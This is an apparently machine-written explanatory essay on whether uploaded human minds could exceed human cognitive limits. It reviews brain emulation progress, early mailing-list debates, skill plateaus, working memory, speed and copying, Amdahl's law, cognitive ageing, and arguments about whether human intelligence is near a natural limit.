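# Could human mind uploads surpass human cognitive limits by examining and changing themselves?

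## Mind uploads and the argument that they could surpass human limits

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer. A machine would scan a brain in fine detail, software would turn the scan into a working model, and a computer would run the model. A program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would is called a whole brain emulation, and the mind it runs is called an upload. The economist Robin Hanson calls an upload an "em". Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal.

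Much of the philosophical writing on uploading is about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. A separate question is whether an upload could surpass human cognitive limits. No one can open up their own brain, find whatever makes them slow at arithmetic, and rewrite it. An upload would exist as data in a computer's memory, where anyone with the right permissions could inspect any neuron, copy the whole mind and alter it. Some writers infer that uploaded people would learn how their minds work and improve them past every human limit. Sceptics answer that being able to read a brain does not mean understanding it, or that no mind can fully understand itself.

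### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford, splits mind uploading into scanning, interpretation and simulation. Scanning means preserving a brain, cutting it into slices and imaging them. The workshop's participants settled on a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can measure 50 nanometres or less. In the interpretation step, software traces each neuron through the stack of images, finds the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), sorts the cells into types and estimates how each part responds to signals. The simulation then applies mathematical rules to the resulting database, moment by moment, so that each simulated neuron fires when the original would have. A simulated body and surroundings give the mind something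 to see and touch.

Slicing destroys the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two alternatives. Tiny devices might each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no biological neurons remained, or a noninvasive scanner far finer than today's could leave the brain intact. Ideally, any of these methods would produce what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph, in which a computational element duplicates the inputs and outputs of each neuron.

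An upload would have to reproduce the brain's internal steps as well as the person's outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none, because it would go through the same internal steps as the brain. This difference is crucial for self-improvement because a person who inspected a mere imitation of their mind would learn how the imitation works, not how their mind works.

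Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a brain can be emulated without understanding how it works as a whole. Emulation would require low-level facts about the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from one moment to the next, but not an explanation of why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if the brain binds concepts together through coherent rhythms of firing, correctly simulated neurons would produce those rhythms even if the programmer had never heard of them. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already asked what would happen if people learned to model small brain units, and so to upload themselves, before anyone knew how to build a human-level artificial intelligence.

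Sandberg and Bostrom state the limits of the hypothesis. Researchers must know which features of a neuron matter before they can decide what to scan, and they need some grasp of higher-level function to check whether the copy works. Emulation also requires a level of detail below which a summary is enough. Lasers have such a level, so a physicist can predict the light without following each atom. Turbulent fluids don't have one, and if the brain is like them in this respect, emulation fails. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level is between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside compartments of a cell.

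An upload made this way would be a program that nobody designed, so there would be no record of what each part is for. The people who built it might know little more about the parts' functions than neuroscientists did before the scan.

A "human-level" upload has the abilities of an ordinary or gifted human, with no improvement beyond the change of hardware. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, while an "individual" emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A mathematician's upload would know her theorems and get stuck where she does. It might reach that point sooner, but how much speed would help it get further depends on what kind of plateau it has reached. An upload could outdo humans at mathematics whether or not it was conscious or the same person as the original. Chalmers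 thinks a good enough upload would be conscious but is unsure whether it would be the same person.

### How far emulation has got

Brain emulation is a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Its most visible progress is in connectomes, maps of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them. As of September 2025, complete connectomes at the resolution of single synapses existed only for small animals, according to the same survey:

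| Animal | Synapse-level mapping |
|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets |
| Adult fruit fly | Female brain; male brain and nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with tracing and proofreading under way |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex: about 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses |
| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain |

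In the human sample, researchers had fully proofread 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace than a larval fish's. The images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

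An emulation also has to capture how neurons behave, not just how they are wired. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually and at the same time. The larval zebrafish comes closest, at about 80% of the brain. In mice, light scatters too much for microscopes to resolve single cells deeper than about a millimetre and a half. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore conclude that emulating a mammal will require predicting what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. Nobody can do this reliably yet, so even the copying approach depends on a substantial scientific discovery, though one about neurons in general rather than about how a mind works.

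The best-known attempt to run a connectome used a fruit fly's. In March 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), by the head of the company Eon Systems, announced an "uploaded fly" with 91% behavioural accuracy. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more modest account. The team had connected an existing brain model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing virtual body. Separately trained controllers produced the walking. The engineers set by hand how strongly given neurons steered the body, and learning and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. The 91% matches the score that Zanichelli and colleagues report for the brain model without a body, on 164 predictions in a study centred on feeding and grooming. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected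 that a body with ready-made walking routines can look like a fly even when random signals drive it, so showing an emulation would require comparing the model's internal activity with a real fly's.

That September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the HHMI Janelia research campus with Google and other partners. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*, and hobbyists soon had it "playing" video games. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Such a map, called a connectome, gives the number of synapses between two neurons but omits how strong each synapse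 is, how long its signal takes and what electrical properties the cells have. Mineault adds that wiring varies little from fly to fly and determines most of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning shapes much of what a mammal's cortex does. A fly's brain is therefore easier to reproduce from a connectome than a mammal's.

Size is no longer the obstacle to simulating a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on 18,432 nodes of a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But the model doesn't contain anyone's memories. They built it from magnetic resonance images, which are far too coarse to show a synapse, and the program saves computer memory by regenerating synapses by computation instead of storing them.

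Learning is the most serious omission in present brain models for an upload that is supposed to study itself, because a model that cannot form new memories cannot find anything out. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, sets goals of a coarse-grained twin of the mouse brain within five years, a primate connectome twin in ten and a functional twin of the human brain in twenty. Even if the last goal is met, in the mid-2040s, the model would not necessarily be a copy of any particular person's brain.

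### The exchange of March 1999

The dispute over what uploads could do by examining and changing themselves predates the fly maps. An early exchange took place on the Extropians mailing list, which was for people who hoped to transcend human limits through technology. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (1999) mentioned the danger of the first enhanced human "running amuck". The next morning, in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Brown (1999) asked why anyone should worry about a human upload at all.

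Billy Brown argued that a single uploaded person was unlikely to make vast improvements to a brain, which the best available theory described as a huge mass of interconnected neural nets. By the time this person had finished a first "primitive neurohack", there would be many other uploads. He wrote that a purpose-built AI could grow because it would have a module for writing code and an architecture that a mind could understand with a reasonable amount of thought. Any system without that internal simplicity would have "a much flatter enhancement curve (albeit still exponential)". Anders Sandberg, later co-author of the 2008 roadmap, replied "Exactly" in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999) and added that when somebody has a technology, others usually have it too or are close behind.

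Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: Upgrading*, thought the lone upload's position was "even worse than that", because making sense of the brain's low-level algorithms would be like looking for the spirit of a work of art by examining it pixel by pixel. He also agreed with Brown about architecture, and added that a self-improving system needs documentation, especially of the interfaces between its parts. Still, he expected people to succeed eventually, and he sketched how he would go about it.

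He would leave the brain's modules alone at first and decode the signals that pass between them. He could then process a module's output after the module had finished, plug in something new, or replace a module outright. The first addition would be a module for understanding neurons. The thread's word for such a module is "domdule", which *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) expands as "domain module". He would also try to reprogram the visual cortex, which scientists understand comparatively well, to model neurons instead of light. Then he would look for modules that work by searching through possibilities and give them more computing power. Throughout, he would keep backups and operate on a duplicate.

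Decoding the interfaces is the cleverest part of the plan, because programmers routinely use components without having seen their insides. It depends on the brain having modules with fairly clean boundaries and simpler signals between them, which Yudkowsky presumed, "although not necessarily". The plan for the visual cortex seems circular, because rewiring it to perceive neurons would itself be major brain surgery, and the surgeon would have to perform it before having the sense that was supposed to make such surgery feasible.

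They disagreed more sharply about speed. Yudkowsky reasoned that a brain needs a lot of memory relative to processing power, so a computer with enough memory to hold an upload would have processing power to spare. He thought the first upload might run at "days per second, or even years per second". At one day per second, it would experience ten years in about an hour, leaving no time for Brown's crowd of other uploads to assemble. Brown (1999), in *RE: Upgrading*, replied that speed does not make anyone smarter, that a very fast upload would go mad from isolation, and that it was already hard to work out what a network of even a few hundred neurons is doing.

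Half of the guess about memory holds for present hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single leading chip can do the arithmetic fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes. Spreading the model over many chips provides enough memory, but the chips must then exchange signals constantly, and the links between them become a bottleneck. Spare processing power therefore does not translate directly into extra subjective years. Brown's point about understanding applies at any speed, but it is weaker for a fast upload, which would have more subjective time to try to understand its own brain.

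### The argument in six premises

Nobody in the thread laid out the optimistic case step by step. Most of the pieces appear in Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, a survey of the ways in which minds running on computers might outdo biological ones. Arranged as an argument, they look like this:

1. An upload can read and copy its own workings.
2. Reading them would let it understand them.
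3. Understanding them would show it which changes raise its ability.
4. Human ability is not at a natural limit, so such changes exist.
5. The upload can test changes safely.
6. Each gain in ability makes further gains easier.

Premise 1 nearly follows from what an emulation is, provided that whoever controls the computer lets the upload read its memory. Without that permission, an upload would have no more access to its own neurons than a biological person has. Even with it, the upload would have to examine itself as a neuroscientist examines a scan, because being emulated does not let a mind perceive its own neurons.

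Brown's objection is to premise 2. An emulation would make a mind's parts readable and writable, but they wouldn't necessarily be organised so that a reader could tell what each part does. Sotala grants that designers could make an artificial intelligence easy to understand and even give it its own design documents, while things "may be harder for uploads", especially if uploading arrives before neuroscience is complete. The copying method makes that order of events quite likely. But Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience, so a great deal of understanding might follow soon after the first one ran.

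Premise 3 is separate because understanding a mechanism does not always reveal how to improve it. An engineer can know exactly how a bridge carries its load without knowing how to build one twice as long. Sotala does suggest some possible improvements. Some require little theory, such as mimicking the effects of known drugs or neurosurgery, or editing out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. Others require a lot, such as a "codic cortex" (an idea Sotala takes from a later work of Yudkowsky's) that would perceive the structure of computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. This idea clearly develops from the 1999 plan for the visual cortex.

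Premise 4 is a claim about biology, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone ever builds an emulation. Premise 5 depends on copying. Sotala imagines making thousands or even millions of copies, each with a different modification, testing them long and intensively, and deleting the ones that do badly. If uploads are people, deleting them is a very serious moral problem. There is also a practical problem, because a change may alter what the upload wants, and an upload that has made itself content may see nothing to repair. For premise 6, Sotala gives the example of an artificial intelligence that improves its pattern recognition, notices inefficiencies in itself that it had missed, and uses the computing time it saves to look for more. The example doesn't show whether an emulated brain has inefficiencies that it could find and fix this way.

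Although the first three premises form a chain, the argument can survive if premise 2 is false. An upload that can copy itself and test the copies could try changes more or less at random and keep whatever worked, as natural selection did, without understanding why. This would take a very large number of trials, nearly all of them useless or harmful.

### A modest and a strong conclusion

People who argue about self-improving uploads often have different outcomes in mind. The modest conclusion is that uploads would come to somewhat exceed the best humans. The strong conclusion is that they would enter runaway growth, in which each improvement enables them to make the next and no limit near the human range stops them.

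The modest conclusion needs premises 1, 4 and 5, but only a small part of premises 2 and 3, and it does not need premise 6. The upload would have to understand a few of its mechanisms well enough to find a few useful changes, or else search for such changes blindly. Ridding an average person of fatigue would improve that person without surpassing the best humans. Premise 4 must therefore hold for changes that still work at the top of the human range, most plausibly in the upload of someone already at that level.

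The strong conclusion needs demanding versions of all six premises. The upload must understand the abilities it uses to improve itself, and must keep understanding them as its mind becomes less like the brains neuroscientists have studied. Human ability must lie far below any limit, since a little headroom would soon run out. The tests must catch slow-acting harm over a long series of changes, each built on the one before. Premise 6 must hold even though easy improvements tend to come first. If the first round of changes adds ten points on some scale of ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before it, the upload's total gain will never reach twenty points, however many rounds it completes.

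Brown's own forecast doesn't fit neatly with either conclusion. A flatter curve that is "still exponential" has no ceiling, so the forecast allows that uploads might one day go far beyond human ability. Brown's claim was about how fast they would improve. An ability that doubles every fifty years and one that doubles every week both grow exponentially, but only weekly doubling would let the first upload leave everybody else behind.

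## Human cognitive plateaus and what more speed, time and copies would change

A cognitive plateau is a level at which a person or the whole species stops improving. Extra speed, time or copies would help an upload with some plateaus much more than with others, depending on the cause. For example, a mathematician may be stuck on a proof because her way of working has stopped improving, although a better one exists. She may be past the age at which people solve unfamiliar problems best. Or the proof may require her to hold more in mind at once than any human can.

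### Skills that level off with practice

People who practise a skill usually improve quickly and then level off. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued that this plateau isn't an innate limit. According to The Incidental Economist's *Why skills plateau*, he thought that after about 50 hours of practice learners rarely make very bad mistakes, so they stop paying close attention and carry on by habit.

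*A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes a memory experiment in which a volunteer, S.F., heard random digits at one per second and tried to repeat them in order. Each correct answer lengthened the next sequence by one digit, and each mistake shortened it by one. S.F. began at about 7 digits. After slightly more than 200 hours of practice over 18 months, he could repeat about 70.

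S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and he turned the digits into running times. For example, 3492 became 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. This got him to 18 digits, but he stalled there because he could keep only three or four groups in order. He started improving again when he combined the groups into larger ones. A second volunteer invented a similar code based on dates and times of day, but she never found a way to organise the groups. She levelled off at about 18 digits, and eventually lost motivation and quit. A third volunteer, also a runner, learned S.F.'s system from the experimenters, and after about 75 hours he was ahead of where S.F. had been at that stage.

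*The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*, by Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues, reserves the word "asymptote" for a limit that comes from the underlying mechanism. In these terms, S.F.'s 18 digits would be a plateau, which a new method can take someone past. Raising an asymptote requires a better tool or some enhancement of the brain. In the 1960s high jumpers seemed to be near an asymptote, because records were rising only in small steps. Then Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic title with a new technique, the "flop", and jumpers using it later raised the world record to heights that the older techniques never reached. People often can't tell a plateau from an asymptote until somebody gets past it.

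Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine people each played 248 short games of Space Fortress, a complex video game. The average score rose smoothly, but no individual's did. Players stayed level for long stretches, got worse while they tried something new, and sometimes leapt ahead. Around the 150th game, one player's scores swung wildly while he developed a tactic that the researchers, who had programmed that version of the game, had not known was possible. Very few players discovered it.

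Many people stay on a plateau because a better method would make them worse at first. Typists who look at the keys could become faster by learning to touch-type, but they would be slower for a while, and many go back to their old way. Moving faster doesn't make up for a poor method, either. Gray and Banerjee (2021), in *Constructing Expertise*, found that how fast people can press the keys is not what limits their skill at Tetris.

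### Reasoning that declines with age

Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, such as abstract reasoning and mental speed, from crystallised abilities, which consist of acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, compared the two in 1,660 American adults who took the newest version of a standard intelligence test in 2023 and early 2024. The researchers adjusted the scores for differences in education and put them on a scale where adults aged 25 to 34 average about 100 and the standard deviation is about 15:

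| Ability | Age 20–24 | 45–54 | 65–69 | 75–79 | 85–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 100.9 | 103.7 | 103.3 | 103.5 | 94.1 |
| Working memory | 99.3 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 83.5 |
| Fluid reasoning | 101.2 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 78.1 |
| Processing speed | 103.5 | 97.2 | 88.3 | 80.8 | 73.2 |

Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, comes closest to what people usually mean by mental flexibility. On average, people in their late seventies scored more than one standard deviation lower on it than people in their early twenties, while the two groups hardly differed in verbal comprehension. But the groups were born half a century apart and differed in education and other ways, so aging may not explain the whole gap.

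Following the same people over time avoids that problem. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (Novotný, Klil-Drori and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on 14,389 adults in China, the United States and the Czech Republic, each tested twice about eight years apart. Participants who were 31 to 40 at the start lost an average of 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the decline was much faster after 60. But many people held steady and some improved, so age predicts the average change much better than it predicts the change in a particular mathematician.

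### The ceiling that people share

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep ready for use while thinking. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) showed people a series of items for a quarter of a second each and asked them to reproduce the series. When the series had three items, people recalled 2.6 on average, after a correction for guessing. When it had twelve, in four sets of three, they recalled about 4.6, less than twice as many.

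Researchers disagree about what limits working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two theories. In one, working memory has about four slots. In the other, any number of items can share a common resource, but each added item makes the rest less precise. On both theories, people can keep very little in mind accurately.

S.F.'s training did not remove this limit. When the experimenters switched him from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory still held only three or four units, and that he had learned to pack more digits into each unit by drawing on long-term memory. According to *Phase-coding memories in mind*, working memory capacity is a stable trait that strongly predicts a person's fluid intelligence. This correlation doesn't prove that enlarging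 working memory would make anyone more intelligent, but it does make working memory a plausible limit on human thought.

### What running faster would do

Suppose an upload has no insight into its own workings but can change its speed, copy itself, return to an earlier saved state and rent more computers. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of such minds. Hanson assumes that brains are still poorly understood when uploading arrives, so nobody can usefully reorganise an upload beyond a limited set of tweaks.

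Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year. At that speed, S.F.'s 200 hours of practice would take 12 minutes, and the whole 18 months, including the days off, would take about 13 hours.

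The upload would still have to live through those 18 months. Speed reduces the calendar time that practice takes but does not make it less tedious, so a volunteer who gave up after a hundred hours of practice would presumably still do so, though only six minutes of calendar time would have passed. Speed is most useful for a person whose skill has levelled off for lack of time and who still wants to improve.

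The benefit of speed also depends on what the upload is working on. At 1,000 times human speed, a laboratory experiment that takes an hour would seem to take six weeks, and one that takes a day would seem to take almost three years. Mathematicians and programmers would spend much less time waiting. Hanson suggests that a very fast upload might spend a subjective lifetime building a single piece of software.

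### Many copies and Amdahl's law

Training a human expert takes decades, and the expertise dies with the expert. Only one upload would need to learn a skill, because copies made of it afterwards would have the skill too. Hanson therefore expects employers of uploads to want workers who perform consistently but trainees who vary a lot, since employers can copy the best trainee and ignore the others.

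Copying uploads and selecting the best would be a powerful way off a skill plateau. If only a few players in a hundred find the best tactic in Space Fortress, a hundred copies could practise the game, and the most successful could become the template for the next hundred, without anyone needing to understand how its brain had changed. Copying would also solve the typist's problem, because one copy could keep working in the old way while another learned to touch-type.

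The method has two weaknesses. Copies start with the same habits and blind spots, so a hundred copies of one person would probably explore fewer tactics than a hundred strangers. And copies that discover different things would have to teach each other as people do, unless someone found a way to merge minds, a possibility that Sotala mentions.

Copies can also share the work on one large problem, but some steps have to wait for the results of others. Sotala illustrates the consequence with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction *f* of a task can be divided among *n* processors, then the whole task gets faster by a factor of

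1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 95% of the work is divisible and there are 1,000 processors, the speedup is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20 times. Even a million processors would not raise it above 20, because the remaining 5% would still take just as long.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If a research project would take one person 100 years, and copies could share 95 years of that work, a thousand copies would finish the shared part in about five weeks. One of them would still need five years to do the rest. Running that copy 1,000 times faster would shorten the part that can't be shared from five years to less than two days, provided that it consists of thinking and not waiting for experiments.

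Extra processors can add only so much speed, for a similar reason. At some point, adding more chips would leave them waiting for data from each other, because the links between them are a bottleneck. Only faster chips or links would help then.

Sotala adds the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people who get more processors often take on bigger problems, so the divisible part grows while the sequential part stays about the same. A thousand copies might not finish a proof much sooner than twenty would, but they could check far more special cases. Whether this helps our mathematician depends on whether she needs more cases checked or a new idea.

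### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) stipulates that intelligence and speed are independent, so a mind that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. This lets him distinguish a "speed explosion", in which minds run ever faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which they become ever more intelligent, and point out that either could happen without the other.

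A problem that would take a particular person 500 years to solve is in practice beyond that person, because nobody has a working life that long. An upload of the same person running at ten times human speed could solve it in 50 calendar years, and one running at 1,000 times human speed could solve it in six months. To everyone else, the upload would seem to have surpassed a human limit. But by Chalmers's stipulation its intelligence would be unchanged, because the original person could have solved the problem with enough time.

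The stipulation reasonably describes the upload, but it fits awkwardly with another of Chalmers's stipulations, that intelligence is measured purely by behaviour. Any real test of behaviour has a time limit. If the limit is a calendar lifetime, the faster upload passes a test that the original fails. The disagreement is then about whether a "human cognitive limit" is the most a person can achieve in a lifetime, which speed clearly raises, or the most a person could grasp given unlimited time.

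For the second, it matters why the problem takes 500 years. It may consist of many steps, each within human reach, with results that can be written down. Humanity already solves such problems by passing work from one generation to the next, and a fast upload would work through all the steps alone. But if the crucial step requires someone to see how eight unfamiliar things fit together at once, a mind that can hold only four may fail even after 500 years because it still can't hold all eight.

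The boundary between these cases is not sharp, because practice can make the unfamiliar familiar. S.F. could not have held 70 separate digits in mind at the start, but after 200 hours of practice he could recall them as a hierarchy of running times. A mathematician who spent a century on one subject might likewise compress eight ideas into two. S.F. showed no sign of approaching a limit when Chase and Ericsson wrote, but remembering digits is a narrow task, and his skill didn't extend to letters.

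### Would uploads grow old?

Using 500 subjective years also requires a mind that stays flexible for that long, and Hanson doubts that an upload's would. Brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become less flexible as they gain experience. He expects uploads to become uncompetitive with younger ones and retire within a few subjective centuries. At 1,000 times human speed, a three-century career would take less than four months of calendar time. He expects productivity to peak at a subjective age of 50 or more, which is later than the peak of fluid reasoning but plausible for work that also draws on accumulated knowledge.

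Hanson's claim relies partly on an analogy with software, which tends to become harder to change as programmers modify it. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange from 2016, one participant called this "software rot" and noted that attempts to rejuvenate old systems have had only limited success. Lemire had already rejected the analogy in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015). The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, contains over 20 million lines of code by more than 14,000 programmers, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Lemire blames much of human mental ageing on physical damage, such as lost neurons and inflammation, which software would not suffer.

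Linux is a weaker counterexample for uploads than for designed artificial intelligence. Its programmers can divide it into modules, test their changes and replace whole components because they understand the parts they are changing. An upload that doesn't understand its own workings can only keep learning, as a brain does.

Whether uploads would decline with age therefore depends on why people do. Novotný and colleagues suggest that ageing blood vessels and damage to the brain's long-distance wiring may explain why attention and reasoning decline before memory. An upload has no blood vessels, so it would escape further damage of this kind, but the scan would copy any existing damage. By contrast, *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014) argues that older adults perform differently because they know more and have more to search through. In its simulations, learning models reproduced the patterns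 seen in ageing adults just by acquiring more knowledge. An upload would have the same problem. Lemire replies that good search methods don't slow down in proportion to the amount stored, and that people forget what they rarely use.

Artificial neural networks show that a learning system can lose flexibility without any physical wear. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as or worse than a much simpler linear network, although the tasks had not become harder.

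Larger neural networks keep their ability to learn new things for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in rotation. After each round, they tested how efficiently a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. The two smallest models started getting worse at this after the first round, and one with 83 million parameters (adjustable numbers) only after the seventh. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size, so the researchers think that size alone is unlikely to prevent the problem.

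This supports Hanson's idea that experience can cause inflexibility, but not the estimate of a few centuries. Brains learn differently from these networks, and no human brain has had 300 years of experience. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose much less of their ability to learn when their tasks change gradually. Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values. This doesn't require knowing what the units do, so something similar might work for an upload that doesn't understand itself, though it would mean editing the brain as well as running it.

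### Restoring an earlier self

A simpler remedy is to go back to a saved copy. For fatigue, Sotala describes saving an upload when it is rested and motivated, running it until it tires, then deleting it and restarting the saved copy. Hanson expects uploads to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close, and estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. However, an upload would learn from its spur's experience only what the spur wrote down or otherwise reported.

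The same trade-off applies over a lifetime. An upload that has become rigid at a subjective age of 300 could restart from a snapshot taken at 30. This would restore its flexibility but erase 270 years of learning. An upload could not go back further than the day of its scan, so someone scanned at 60 would never get back the fluid reasoning they had at 25.

Notes would preserve some of the learning, but reading them takes time. Suppose that an upload works on the 500-year problem in careers of 50 subjective years and starts each career from the same snapshot. Suppose also that it needs one year to absorb every ten years' worth of earlier progress. The second career begins with five years of reading and adds 45 years of progress. The third begins with nine and a half years of reading. After ten careers the upload has made about 326 years' worth of progress, and it will never reach 500, because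 reading that much earlier work would take a whole career. If it could read twice as fast, it would finish in the fourteenth career.

These figures are only illustrative, and an upload could improve on them. It need not reread everything, and it could take new snapshots at an age when it has learned a lot but is still flexible. Hanson also expects retirement at very slow speeds to be cheap, so a retired copy could still answer its successor's questions. Even so, restoring snapshots turns one very long life into something like a scientific tradition, in which each generation has to learn what the last one knew.

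### What more hardware would leave in place

Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware might provide "something like a greater working memory equivalent", letting a mind pursue more trains of thought and consider more things in each decision. In support, Sotala cites evidence that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species.

This could be true of a mind designed to use the hardware. But an emulation is a model of a fixed set of neurons and connections. On a computer twice as large, it would still have the same neurons and hold only three or four items in mind at once. A bigger brain has more neurons connected to the rest, and giving an upload more neurons would mean changing its design, either blindly or with understanding. Extra copies could pursue more trains of thought, but two minds that each hold four items are not equivalent to one mind that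 holds eight together.

Notes and diagrams would help, as they help people now. A fast upload could consult them very often, and with enough practice it could pack more into each item it holds in mind. The limit would still constrain it most with new material it has not yet learned to compress, which is common at the edge of a research field.

Speed and copying would therefore let uploads get past most plateaus in practice, given enough motivation and some variety among the copies. They would also spare uploads further bodily damage and let them undo any rigidity that comes from experience, though the uploads would lose some learning in the process. The limit on working memory that all humans share would not change. Still, the upload of an outstanding mathematician could produce more in a year than any human does in a lifetime, without knowing anything about its own neurons. Someone would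 have to change the mind itself for it to understand what no human could in any amount of time.

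## Whether human intelligence is near a natural limit

The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is that a better version of an upload's mind is possible. Otherwise, changing that mind could not make it more able. The premise is about what brains and other minds could be like, so there can be evidence for and against it before anyone builds an emulation.

### Why a better emulation is not a cleverer one

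Chalmers relies on a similar claim, called the extension premise, in arguing that machines will eventually far exceed human intelligence. The premise is that if human-level artificial intelligence (AI) exists, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow within decades, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it.

The argument for this premise depends on extendible methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers who had trained a human-level system could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

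Emulation resembles reproduction in that doing it better doesn't necessarily produce intelligence above the human level. A crude emulation might forget things or slur its words, and a finer scan could correct these faults. But once the emulation behaves just as the original person would, more detail won't make it more capable. If that person can't follow a proof, the emulation can't either. Chalmers concludes that emulation "on its own is not clearly a path" to intelligence above the human level.

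Uploading might still lead to greater intelligence in three ways. Uploads running on fast hardware or in large groups might design a more intelligent AI sooner than biological people could. Researchers might learn enough from simulated brains to build a better mind another way. Or engineers might modify the emulated brains themselves. Only modification would make an uploaded person more intelligent. The other two would produce a separate machine and leave the uploaded person as limited as before. The extension premise could therefore be true even if no upload ever surpassed the best humans.

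The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that "small finite extendibility is enough" for this step. A modification method that works only slightly beyond the level of the best humans would still support the conclusion that uploads could somewhat exceed them.

Chalmers describes two ways in which even this could fail. Humans might be at a limit point, already as intelligent as any system could be. Or they might be at a local maximum, where more intelligent systems are possible but no easy path leads to them from systems like us. If each possible design for a mind is a place in a landscape, and height is intelligence, then a limit point is the summit of the highest mountain. A local maximum is the top of a smaller hill, where every short step leads down although there is higher ground across the valley.

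Chalmers finds neither possibility very plausible. The local maximum is the more serious worry for an upload, because an upload starts from the human brain's design, while a machine designed from scratch could start from a different one.

### The coincidence argument

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues that human intelligence is unlikely to be near a natural limit. A species has to reach some minimum level of intelligence before it can build up a culture, do science and wonder whether it is near a limit. Humans are the first species known to have reached that level, and *Homo sapiens* has existed only briefly compared with its predecessor, *Homo erectus*, so humans are probably not far above the minimum. If there is also a maximum for all possible minds, there is no obvious reason for it to be close to that minimum. Yudkowsky writes of such limits that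 "it would be an astonishing coincidence if they centered on the human level".

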